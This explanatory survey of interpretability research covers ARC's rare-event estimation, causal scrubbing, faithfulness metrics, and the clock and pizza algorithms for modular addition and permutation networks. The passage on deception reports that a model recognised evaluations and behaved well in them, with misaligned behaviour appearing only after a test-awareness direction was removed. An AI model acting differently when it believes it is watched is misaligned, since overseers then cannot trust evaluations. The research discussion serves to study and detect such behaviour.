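Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the target error is small enough. The theorem holds on average over random weights, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The researchers expect it to hold for functions like ReLU too, but have not proved this.

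They tested ReLU networks by comparing their estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs. For the same amount of arithmetic, their best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling at width 256 with two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, the advantage fell to between 10 and 100 times. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center attributes to code that has not been seriously optimized.

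The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that a unit outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes its average output a probability. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing 0 once the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It still beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

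The estimates can also guide training, because one can calculate how they would change with each weight. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without showing it any sample inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The hope is that a network trained this way would learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training examples.

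Each of these estimates comes from the weights and a formula for the inputs. Confidence in the method at width 256 still depends partly on behavioral evidence, because the theorem does not cover ReLU or any particular width. Researchers got that evidence by comparing the estimates with runs of similar networks. Their results apply to a new random network, because its weights come from the same distribution, but apply much less well to a trained one.

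### The difficulty with trained networks

Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose X and Y are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all covariances are 0. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would estimate the average of X × Y × Z as 0, but this product is always 1. Such relationships are unlikely in a wide random network, but training may produce them if they improve performance. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one very wide hidden layer where only the final weights are trained.

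The center has also studied small trained networks by hand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Some of them read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest:

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Much more efficient |
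| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | About as efficient |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No estimate that matches sampling |

When the input is two numbers, the network only has to compare them. Its decision depends on the difference between two logits. The possible inputs divide into six regions, and within each region this difference is a linear function of the two numbers. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network multiplies the numbers by factors that differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it errs only when the numbers are almost equal. The error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which agrees with measurements. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

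This approach checks regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 432 weights, the researchers instead looked for meaningful parts, such as a unit that approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They made sense of 5 of the 16 hidden units this way, but most of the other 11 have too many strong connections. They built a larger network by hand from the same idea, and it is right 99% of the time, but they could not use the idea to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. The Alignment Research Center would consider a good estimate for most of the larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough.

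The center suspects that an estimator for trained networks will need advice about which relationships to track, and that a second program will have to collect this advice during training. One reason is that the structure of finished weights could be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, reading them would add nothing useful to observing its behavior, but a record made during training might still help. The evidence would then come from the weights and the training record together, so someone who received only the finished weights would not have it.

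Another difficulty is describing the inputs. Wu and colleagues used Gaussian inputs, which have a formula, but no formula describes the questions people ask a chatbot. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center accepts that people will have to learn about real inputs from samples. He considers this safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to look good to a model's developers, as training may have shaped the model. This argument is less convincing when users choose their inputs to get around a model's safeguards.

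The same researcher says the Alignment Research Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure that a network learned in training. He says that continued failure to find simple examples would be a serious warning sign. David Matolcsi, a former colleague, has written a series of posts about obstacles to the center's plans. The center has opened a public contest to improve its estimates, but the contest is also limited to networks with random weights.

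## The case that every reading of weights still needs tests

The Alignment Research Center made its estimates for random networks from the weights and a formula for the inputs, but Wu and colleagues still compared them with billions of runs. Many interpretability researchers think every reading of weights needs a check like this. They think a pattern in the weights can support a hypothesis about what a network does, but only running the network can show whether the hypothesis is right.

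According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers usually split a network into parts (decompose), say what each part does (describe), and then check those descriptions (validate). To validate them, researchers use the descriptions to predict the network's behavior, then run the network, often after altering some of its parts, to see whether the predictions were right.

### Swapping activations

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was an early attempt to make validation systematic. The method turns an explanation into a list of changes that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then makes them all at once.

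Suppose a network takes three numbers and somebody proposes this explanation:

- Part A checks whether the first number is above 3.
- Part B checks whether the second number is above 3.
- The output depends only on whether at least one check succeeds.

In the input 5, 6, 7, the first number is above 3, so part A should do the same job as on 8, 0, 4. We can replace A's activation with the one it has on 8, 0, 4. We can't do this for part B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't, but we can use B's activation from any input whose second number is above 3. For every other part of the network, we can use its activation from a random input. If performance drops, the explanation has left out something that matters.

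Redwood's researchers tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% was the intact network's performance and 0% was its performance with randomly shuffled labels. An explanation of which heads matter scored 84% or 88% when it included details about some of them, depending on which details. When it included all the details, the score fell to 72%.

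They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, the kind that Elhage and colleagues had studied. In the simple version of that account, the induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head and its queries and values directly from the token embeddings. That version recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction is likely to help. They raised the score to 86% by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding several other connections to the first layer.

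This result strongly supports testing, because the simple account had looked right in the weights. Elhage and colleagues had found the eigenvalues that account predicts in every induction head of their model. Those eigenvalues were good evidence that the mechanism existed, but they weren't enough to determine how much of the performance it explained. The weights did contain a hint of what was missing, because the corrected values in that study linked two induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens, which resembles the three-token comparison.

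Modular addition did better. A researcher commenting on the post had tried causal scrubbing on that account and reported that it held up well.

The method can also accept a wrong explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, it can't distinguish a part that detects one from a part that detects the other. Some parts of a network only suppress a rule of thumb that sometimes gives wrong answers, and an explanation that omits them can score higher on inputs where the rule works. Researchers have since found a false explanation that passed the method's interventions.

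Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that the results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability within a few months. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy.

### Scores that depend on the test

If tests are to decide which readings are right, they should give similar results when researchers make different but reasonable choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that they often don't. Its main example is a circuit, or set of connected parts, that other researchers had found in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is Mary.

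To test the circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the model and compare Mary's logit lead over John's before and after. The original study found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's lead. Miller and colleagues varied the details of the ablation, such as whether to replace a part's whole output or only some of its connections. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, which would mean that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

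Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Take two sentences with these invented numbers:

| Sentence | Full model's lead | Circuit's lead | Percentage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 125% |

Dividing one average lead by the other gives 80%, while averaging the percentages gives 125%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores by averaging percentages. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide a poor match on individual inputs. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports a score above 100%, for a circuit with 3.48 times the full model's lead.

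Ablations can disagree because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries useful information only about position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests for everything the network needs to work, while swapping in a value from another input tests only for what varies between inputs.

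So a faithfulness score is evidence about a reading only when it comes with an exact description of the test. This weakens the claim that tests are a neutral way to judge readings, but it doesn't make an untested reading any more credible.

### What tests and readings can establish about deception

Some people hope interpretability can do what tests can't. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that developers now find jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) only by trying them. He suggests that looking inside a model might let developers systematically block them all.

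Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, once held a similar view about deception but has changed his mind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that no current research, whether or not it looks inside the model, will make people highly confident that a superintelligent system is safe. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but to prove its absence they would have to know that they hadn't missed anything. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. He recommends combining methods that fail in different ways, and admits that forecasts of a research field's limits are highly uncertain.

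In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explains why it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now wants to judge interpretability work by whether it helps with a measurable task. One reason is its experience with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. The team had expected classifiers built from these directions to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. The team had not discovered this during the months it spent improving how closely the directions reproduced the activations.

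Google DeepMind also describes a case in which ordinary tests failed. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behavior 0% of the time, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Changing the activations corrected a misleading test, but the 8% is also a behavioral result, because the researchers had to run the altered model to get it. It is also hard to rule out that the change had side effects.

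A test can also stop measuring what people care about without them noticing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply to Google DeepMind's proposal, supports the change of direction but objects that the team doesn't explain how researchers would detect this problem.

### Hypotheses that come from running the network

Four arguments support the view that readings always need tests. The first is that researchers usually find their hypotheses by watching activations. Nanda and colleagues had to do this to explain the ReLU layer in modular addition, and Redwood's researchers improved their account of induction by repeatedly changing it and checking its score. If a hypothesis came from behavior, it may seem that the evidence for it must rest on behavior too.

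But discovery and justification are separate, so the guarantees of Gross and colleagues don't depend on the ablation that helped them find the mechanism.

This reply works only if the hypothesis has some other support. No proof supports the 86% account of induction. Researchers found it with the help of scores from running the model, and similar scores make it credible. The usual remedy is to test the account on new data, which is more behavioral evidence.

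### Descriptions that fit only approximately

A reading is almost always simpler than the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as a search for intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network. Researchers have to check how faithful a simplification is, and they normally do so by comparing it with the network on a set of inputs. A close match on those inputs may not hold on others.

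Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this with strings of brackets in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and tested whether the networks could choose the right closing bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only correct closing bracket is ")". The networks seemed to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

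The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only their main directions, calculated from 1,000 training strings. With just four directions, the simplified network almost always matched the original's answers on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original had learned.

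Friedman and colleagues also simplified the model without using any data, by making the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. So a description made without data can still be wrong about what the network does in new situations.

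These networks were very small, but the researchers also found gaps in larger models they had trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less closely on other programming languages than on Java. The gaps tended to be larger where a prediction required following an exact rule, such as matching brackets. These are also the cases where people are most likely to describe a network as running an algorithm.

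The best reply is that we can use the weights to calculate how well a description fits the network, without running it on inputs. Suppose we describe the three-unit network introduced earlier as f(x) = x, leaving out its third unit. Runs on inputs from 0 to 99 would show a perfect match. But we can calculate from the weights that the error is 0 up to x = 99.9 and 1000 × (x − 99.9) above that. In a compact proof, pessimal ablation accounts for what the description leaves out, so the bound is valid even if the description is false.

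In practice, this reply doesn't cover large language models, because nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a description of one. Gross and colleagues call the build-up of errors with no known structure a key obstacle to short proofs, and they met it even in a network with one layer and no MLP. Researchers can measure how well a description of a large model fits on more varied inputs, but they can't test every input.

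### Networks whose behavior was already known

The best-known readings of weights are of networks that people could test on every possible input, such as those that do modular addition or find the largest of four numbers. A skeptic can fairly say that nobody learned anything new about these networks' answers by reading their weights.

The readings were meant to show how a network produces its answers, and a complete list of those answers doesn't show that. Some results, such as the cubic proof for 20 numbers and the Alignment Research Center's error rate for the network that compares two real numbers, also concern networks that nobody could have tested on every input.

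However, the skeptic is right that researchers' success at recognizing the algorithms for these tasks doesn't tell us how often people would be right about a network whose task they didn't know. Researchers chose these tasks because they knew what a correct answer was, and in most cases they knew that the network gave it, which made the algorithm much easier to recognize. Unlike a proof, whose steps anyone can check, a person's interpretation of a pattern needs a record of past successes. So far, researchers have built that record by comparing interpretations with behavior.

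### Mistakes in a derivation

People make mistakes when they calculate, and running the network can expose them. Suppose someone reading the three-unit network misplaces a decimal point and concludes that the third unit switches on at 9.99 instead of 99.9. They would then predict an output of 50 + 1000 × (50 − 9.99) = 40,060 for the input 50. A single run would reveal the mistake by returning 50.

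After correcting the decimal point, they predict 50, and the run outputs 50. They conclude that the unit switches on at 99.9 from the constant in the weights. The run couldn't have shown this, since a threshold of 60 or 5,000 would have given the same output. It did make it less likely that they had miscalculated, just as trying a few numbers in an algebraic identity can catch a mistake without proving the identity.

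This does concede that running the network helps, because our confidence in a long derivation should depend on how well people have checked it, and running the network is an easy and effective check. A second person can also repeat the calculation, or a proof assistant can verify each step. Runs also miss some mistakes. For example, the tests on random tokens were unlikely to expose the software bug in Elhage and colleagues' study.

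Running a network can reveal one kind of error that rereading a proof about it cannot. Gross and colleagues left rounding out of their proofs. If rounding changed one of the network's answers, the proof would still be valid, but it would describe a slightly different network from the one on the machine. Including the rounding in the proof would close that gap, and the runs would again serve as a check.

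### Where the demand for tests holds

Whether a reading needs tests depends on the claim it is used to support. A statement about the weights themselves, such as that one entry in an OV table is the largest in its row, needs only a correct calculation. A proved bound on accuracy doesn't need tests to justify it either, if the proof is sound and covers the network as it actually runs, though tests are still a sensible precaution.

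Almost all published claims about how language models work go further than the first kind of statement and lack the kind of proof available for the second. They are claims that a part of the model does a particular job, or that a few parts account for most of its performance on a task. These claims do need tests, and the induction result shows how much an untested account can leave out. Passing the tests makes such a claim more credible for inputs like those tested, but is much weaker evidence of what the model will do on other inputs.

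## Whether the weights settle which algorithm a network runs

Even when an interpretation of a network's weights passes its tests, there can be a competing one. On two small tasks, researchers who studied very similar networks described different algorithms, and each group had evidence for its own. For modular addition, the two algorithms are the rotation algorithm described earlier, now usually called the clock, and one called the pizza. For combining permutations, two accounts of the same kind of network seemed to contradict each other.

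### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention weights fixed to be the same for every input. They compared one network of each kind in detail. Both add perfectly, and both place the numbers on circles.

The clock algorithm multiplies waves in a by waves in b, and attention is one way of doing this. With fixed attention, the hidden layer receives little more than the average of the two points. That average is enough to find the answer. For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, at frequency 1, the steps are:

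1. Place 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°.
2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is at 210°, and its distance from the center is 0.866 of the circle's radius.
3. Double the angle. This gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two angles, sometimes plus a half-turn, so doubling it recovers the sum. For example, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30°, directly opposite 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center. The name comes from the way these lines divide the circle into slices.

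A ReLU layer can double an angle because it can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At 210° this gives 0.37 instead of 0.5, and a similar formula for the sine gives 0.71 instead of 0.87. These two values give an angle of 63°, which is still much closer to 2 o'clock (60°) than to any other hour.

The score for each candidate answer c is then

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

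The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, and the second is the clock algorithm's score. For 8 and 2, which are opposite each other on the clock face, the midpoint is the center, so the first factor is 0. Every answer then scores 0, and this frequency doesn't distinguish between them. The clock algorithm would still give 10, the correct answer, a score of 1.

The network makes up for this weakness by using several frequencies. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair nearly opposite at one frequency is usually closer at another. The fixed-attention network relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that are 26 apart, the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44.

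### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues used three main tests:

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a's embedding and b's | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Independence of the correct answer's logit from a−b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

In the pizza algorithm, nudging either point moves the midpoint by the same amount and so has the same effect on the logits. In the clock algorithm, the effect of nudging a's point depends on where b is. The second test looks for the factor that contains a−b. For the third, the researchers removed parts of the embedding, leaving one circle, to see whether the mistakes depended on a−b. The fixed-attention network then failed completely at particular values of a−b, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on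 a−b. After the removal, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

All three tests require running the network. But for fixed attention, we can get part of the result from the weights. Suppose that a hidden unit's input weights contain waves of only one frequency. By a textbook identity,

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x−y)/2) × cos((x+y)/2)

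The average of the two waves is therefore a wave in a+b multiplied by cos(w(a−b)/2). ReLU doesn't remove this multiplier, because multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A negative multiplier flips the wave and scales the output by the multiplier's absolute value. So the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| must appear in the output of every such unit. A reader can establish this knowing only that attention is fixed and which frequencies each unit receives.

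This shortcut doesn't work with ordinary attention, where the attention weights change with the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp switch between them. In wider networks, the switch to the clock happened at a higher proportion of ordinary attention.

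Knowing both algorithms isn't enough to classify every network. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for a circle. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later detailed analysis.

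### The hidden layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran the network on every input and established that the hidden layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so in a network with fixed attention. They looked at the phase, or sideways shift, of the main wave in each unit's input weights and output weights. They found that a unit's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase φ, and that the units' input phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

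With these patterns, adding up the units approximates the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full circle of phases, from −π to π. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at the unit's phase and whose width depends on the size of the unit's weights. The whole sum is multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the same for every unit with that frequency.

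For the correct answer, the area should be 2/3, or 0.667. With eight evenly spaced units, the rectangles add up to between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on a+b. With 16 units, the range narrows to between 0.65 and 0.69. The trained network has 512 units divided among four main frequencies, but their phases are less evenly spaced.

Yip and colleagues measured the actual error by running every input, and also proved an upper limit on it from the weights. Both are fractions of the typical size of the true area:

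| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height can differ from the curve at any point by at most twice that point's distance from the unit's phase. Adding these differences gives the limit, which covers every a, b and c and takes far less work to calculate than running every pair. But the proof has to assume that all the errors add up in the same direction. In the real network, rectangles that are too high in one place partly cancel rectangles that are too low in another, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

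A limit below 1 is informative, because a layer that always output 0 would have an error of 1. But the limit is more than ten times the actual error, so our confidence that the description is accurate to within 5% comes from running the network. The limit also applies to the hidden layer's calculation, and doesn't guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

The patterns appear in many networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 and found that in 100 of them every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Across those 100 networks, the error they calculated was below 0.1 for 82% of the main frequencies. This supplies the step missing from the reading of modular addition, but only for networks with fixed attention. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had ordinary attention.

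### Pizza networks whose scores look like a clock's

When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of their pizza network, the clock formula fit better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. Anyone who saw only the logits would have chosen the clock algorithm, even though the network's attention was fixed.

The explanation is a smaller wave in the input weights of most units, at twice the unit's main frequency. Its phase is about twice the main phase plus a half-turn. Yip and colleagues calculated that these waves add a term proportional to

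−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are opposite each other, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the extra term supports the correct answer exactly where the pizza algorithm fails. When a and b are the same, it works against the correct answer, but the pizza score is at its highest there. The following table shows this for the correct answer on the 12-hour clock, with an invented strength of 0.3 for the extra term:

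| Difference between a and b | Pizza score | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The clock algorithm would give the same score in every row. The totals are much closer to equal than the pizza scores are, though they aren't equal.

Zhong and colleagues had already found circles at twice the main frequencies and derived a formula of the same form for their effect. They called these circles "accompanying pizzas" but concluded that they didn't matter much, because the main circles gave 99.7% accuracy on their own. This is compatible with what Yip and colleagues found, because the extra waves rarely change which answer has the highest logit but make a large difference to its margin over the others. Zhong and colleagues had also removed the extra waves when they isolated one circle at a time,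 which is probably why the pizza formula fitted their logits so well.

The doubled frequencies are visible in the weights, so the weights contained everything needed to solve this puzzle. But Yip and colleagues realized from the logits that their first account was incomplete.

### One abstract algorithm for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 both when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both groups.

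A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on the circle at a given frequency. On the 12-hour clock, the numbers closest to 2 at frequency 1 are 1 and 3. At frequency 5 they are 7 and 9. If a network narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3 with one frequency and to 7, 2 or 9 with the other, the answer must be 2.

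They trained networks of up to four layers with ordinary, fixed or no attention, under many settings. In the first layer, each unit's input was close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Replacing the units' inputs with these sums did not change accuracy in most settings. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus in all three designs, as their theory predicts. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the groups are exact cosets.

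This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, though much of it comes from running them. It doesn't show that there is no difference between the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different ways of storing data. A description at that level leaves out the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so we can't use it to predict whether a network that has lost all but one frequency will fail on opposite numbers. The clock and pizza descriptions lead to different predictions about this.

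### Shuffling five objects

The second dispute concerns a task that includes modular addition as a special case. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations, and doing one permutation after another always has the same effect as a single permutation. The order can matter. If three cards start as A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, but swapping the last two first gives C A B.

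The 120 permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. The rule must give the same result however we bracket a chain of combinations. The set must contain an element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the numbers on a clock form a group under addition, with 0 as the element that changes nothing.

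The networks receive one of 14,400 possible pairs of permutations and have to name their combination. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network on 40% of the pairs and tests it on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new, but the network has seen each permutation in them during training. The networks in this dispute have a separate embedding for each of the two inputs, one hidden ReLU layer, no attention, and 120 logits.

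### Two accounts of the same networks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains these networks using representations. In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. For a rearrangement of five cards, the matrix can be a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. The entries on its diagonal add up to the number of cards that stay in place.

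This gives a way to find the right answer. Multiplying the matrices of the two permutations combines them, and multiplying the result by the inverse of a candidate answer undoes that candidate. If the candidate is correct, every card returns to its place and the diagonal sum is 5, but if it is wrong by one swap, only three cards return and the sum is 3. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used a slightly smaller version of these matrices, whose diagonal sums are each lower by 1. It also used a representation that is +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number.

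For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score. Chughtai and colleagues therefore presented the clock as one case of a general algorithm for groups.

Some of their evidence comes from the weights. Each embedding could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, exactly the number the two representations need. Other evidence comes from running the network. The two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the remaining variance didn't make the network perform worse. The researchers also found the product matrices in the activations, but did not explain how ReLU units multiply matrices.

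Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and described a different algorithm. In their account, most hidden units detect which coset the answer belongs to. For five cards, a typical coset is the set of all permutations that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

Suppose that a unit has to check whether two shuffles together move a card from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle leaves the card in some place. The second shuffle fills place 1 with the card from some place. The answer is yes if these are the same place. The unit adds one number from each shuffle:

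| Place | Added if the first shuffle leaves the card here | Added if the second shuffle fills place 1 from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only when the places match. If the sum is positive, the unit is active, which rules out every permutation that moves a card from place 5 to place 1. The unit's output weights then lower those permutations' logits relative to the others. A negative sum also rules them out, but ReLU turns it into 0, so the network needs other units to cover those cases. Checking all 25 combinations of starting place and final place is enough to identify the permutation.

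Stander and colleagues concluded that even on such a simple task it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation. They found the pattern in the values that enter the ReLU layer, but they could have found it without running the network. Each value is the sum of one number for the first permutation and one for the second, and both numbers come from tables we can calculate by multiplying the weights. So both groups of researchers were describing the same tables.

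### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both descriptions were true of every network they examined, but neither was complete. The representation account didn't explain the ReLU step. The coset account explained when a unit's two inputs cancel, but many different sets of numbers would cancel at the right times. If some of those numbers were almost equal, the unit would barely respond when it should, and the network could fail.

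The missing structure was a small set of points that the permutations rearrange. For permutations of four objects, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation rearranges them by rotating or reflecting the tetrahedron. For five objects, a common choice is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

Each point's position along a chosen direction gives a number, which we can call its height. In the table above, the five points have heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. All 25 units of this kind use the same five heights. The points also determine the output weights, so an active unit lowers the logit of every candidate that makes the move the unit checks for.

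This is enough to show why the correct answer wins:

- The correct candidate makes only moves whose units receive two numbers that cancel. It has no penalty.
- A wrong candidate makes at least one move for which the two heights differ. Across the whole candidate, the differences add up to 0, because each height appears once with a plus and once with a minus. They can't all be 0, so at least one is positive, and the candidate has a penalty.

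With the heights in the example, the smallest penalty is 2, for a candidate that confuses two points with neighboring heights. The same is true for all 14,400 pairs, because the penalty depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct answer.

The new account also answers a question that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Two representations of these permutations have four dimensions, but networks learn one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the one learned more often needs a set of only five points, and therefore 25 units, while the other needs ten points and 100 units.

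### Turning the rival accounts into proofs

Wu and colleagues then used compact proofs to compare the accounts. For each of 100 networks trained on the 120 permutations, a program builds an idealized network that exactly fits the account being tested. For each input pair, it calculates the correct answer's lead over the other answers in the idealized network. It also calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right on that pair.

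| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the new account combines very different results. The account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many didn't fit the account. In some, the units didn't share the same heights, and in others, some pairs of points had no unit. Among the 55% of networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

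So the proofs confirmed an account that the researchers already believed, and the failed proofs also revealed networks that the researchers didn't understand, even though both older descriptions were true of those networks. The networks with unequal heights also tended to have larger weights and perform slightly worse in training, perhaps because training had reached a poor solution.

A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks, because the program behind it assumes the worst about everything the account leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been unnecessarily harsh. The network adds large constants to its logits, which the account doesn't cover. To be fair to the account, Wu and colleagues trained other networks without these constants, but the guarantee was still 0%.

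Even the successful proofs go through all the inputs. The idealized network needs only one run, because its lead is the same for every pair. But to bound how much the real network differs from the idealized one, the program calculates the hidden layer for all 14,400 pairs. It saves time by not calculating the 120 logits for each pair.

### Interventions that could not decide

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing the network and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 can't be divided into cosets of the kind the account needs, so the account must be false for those networks.

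| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input to the hidden layer | 0% | 0% |
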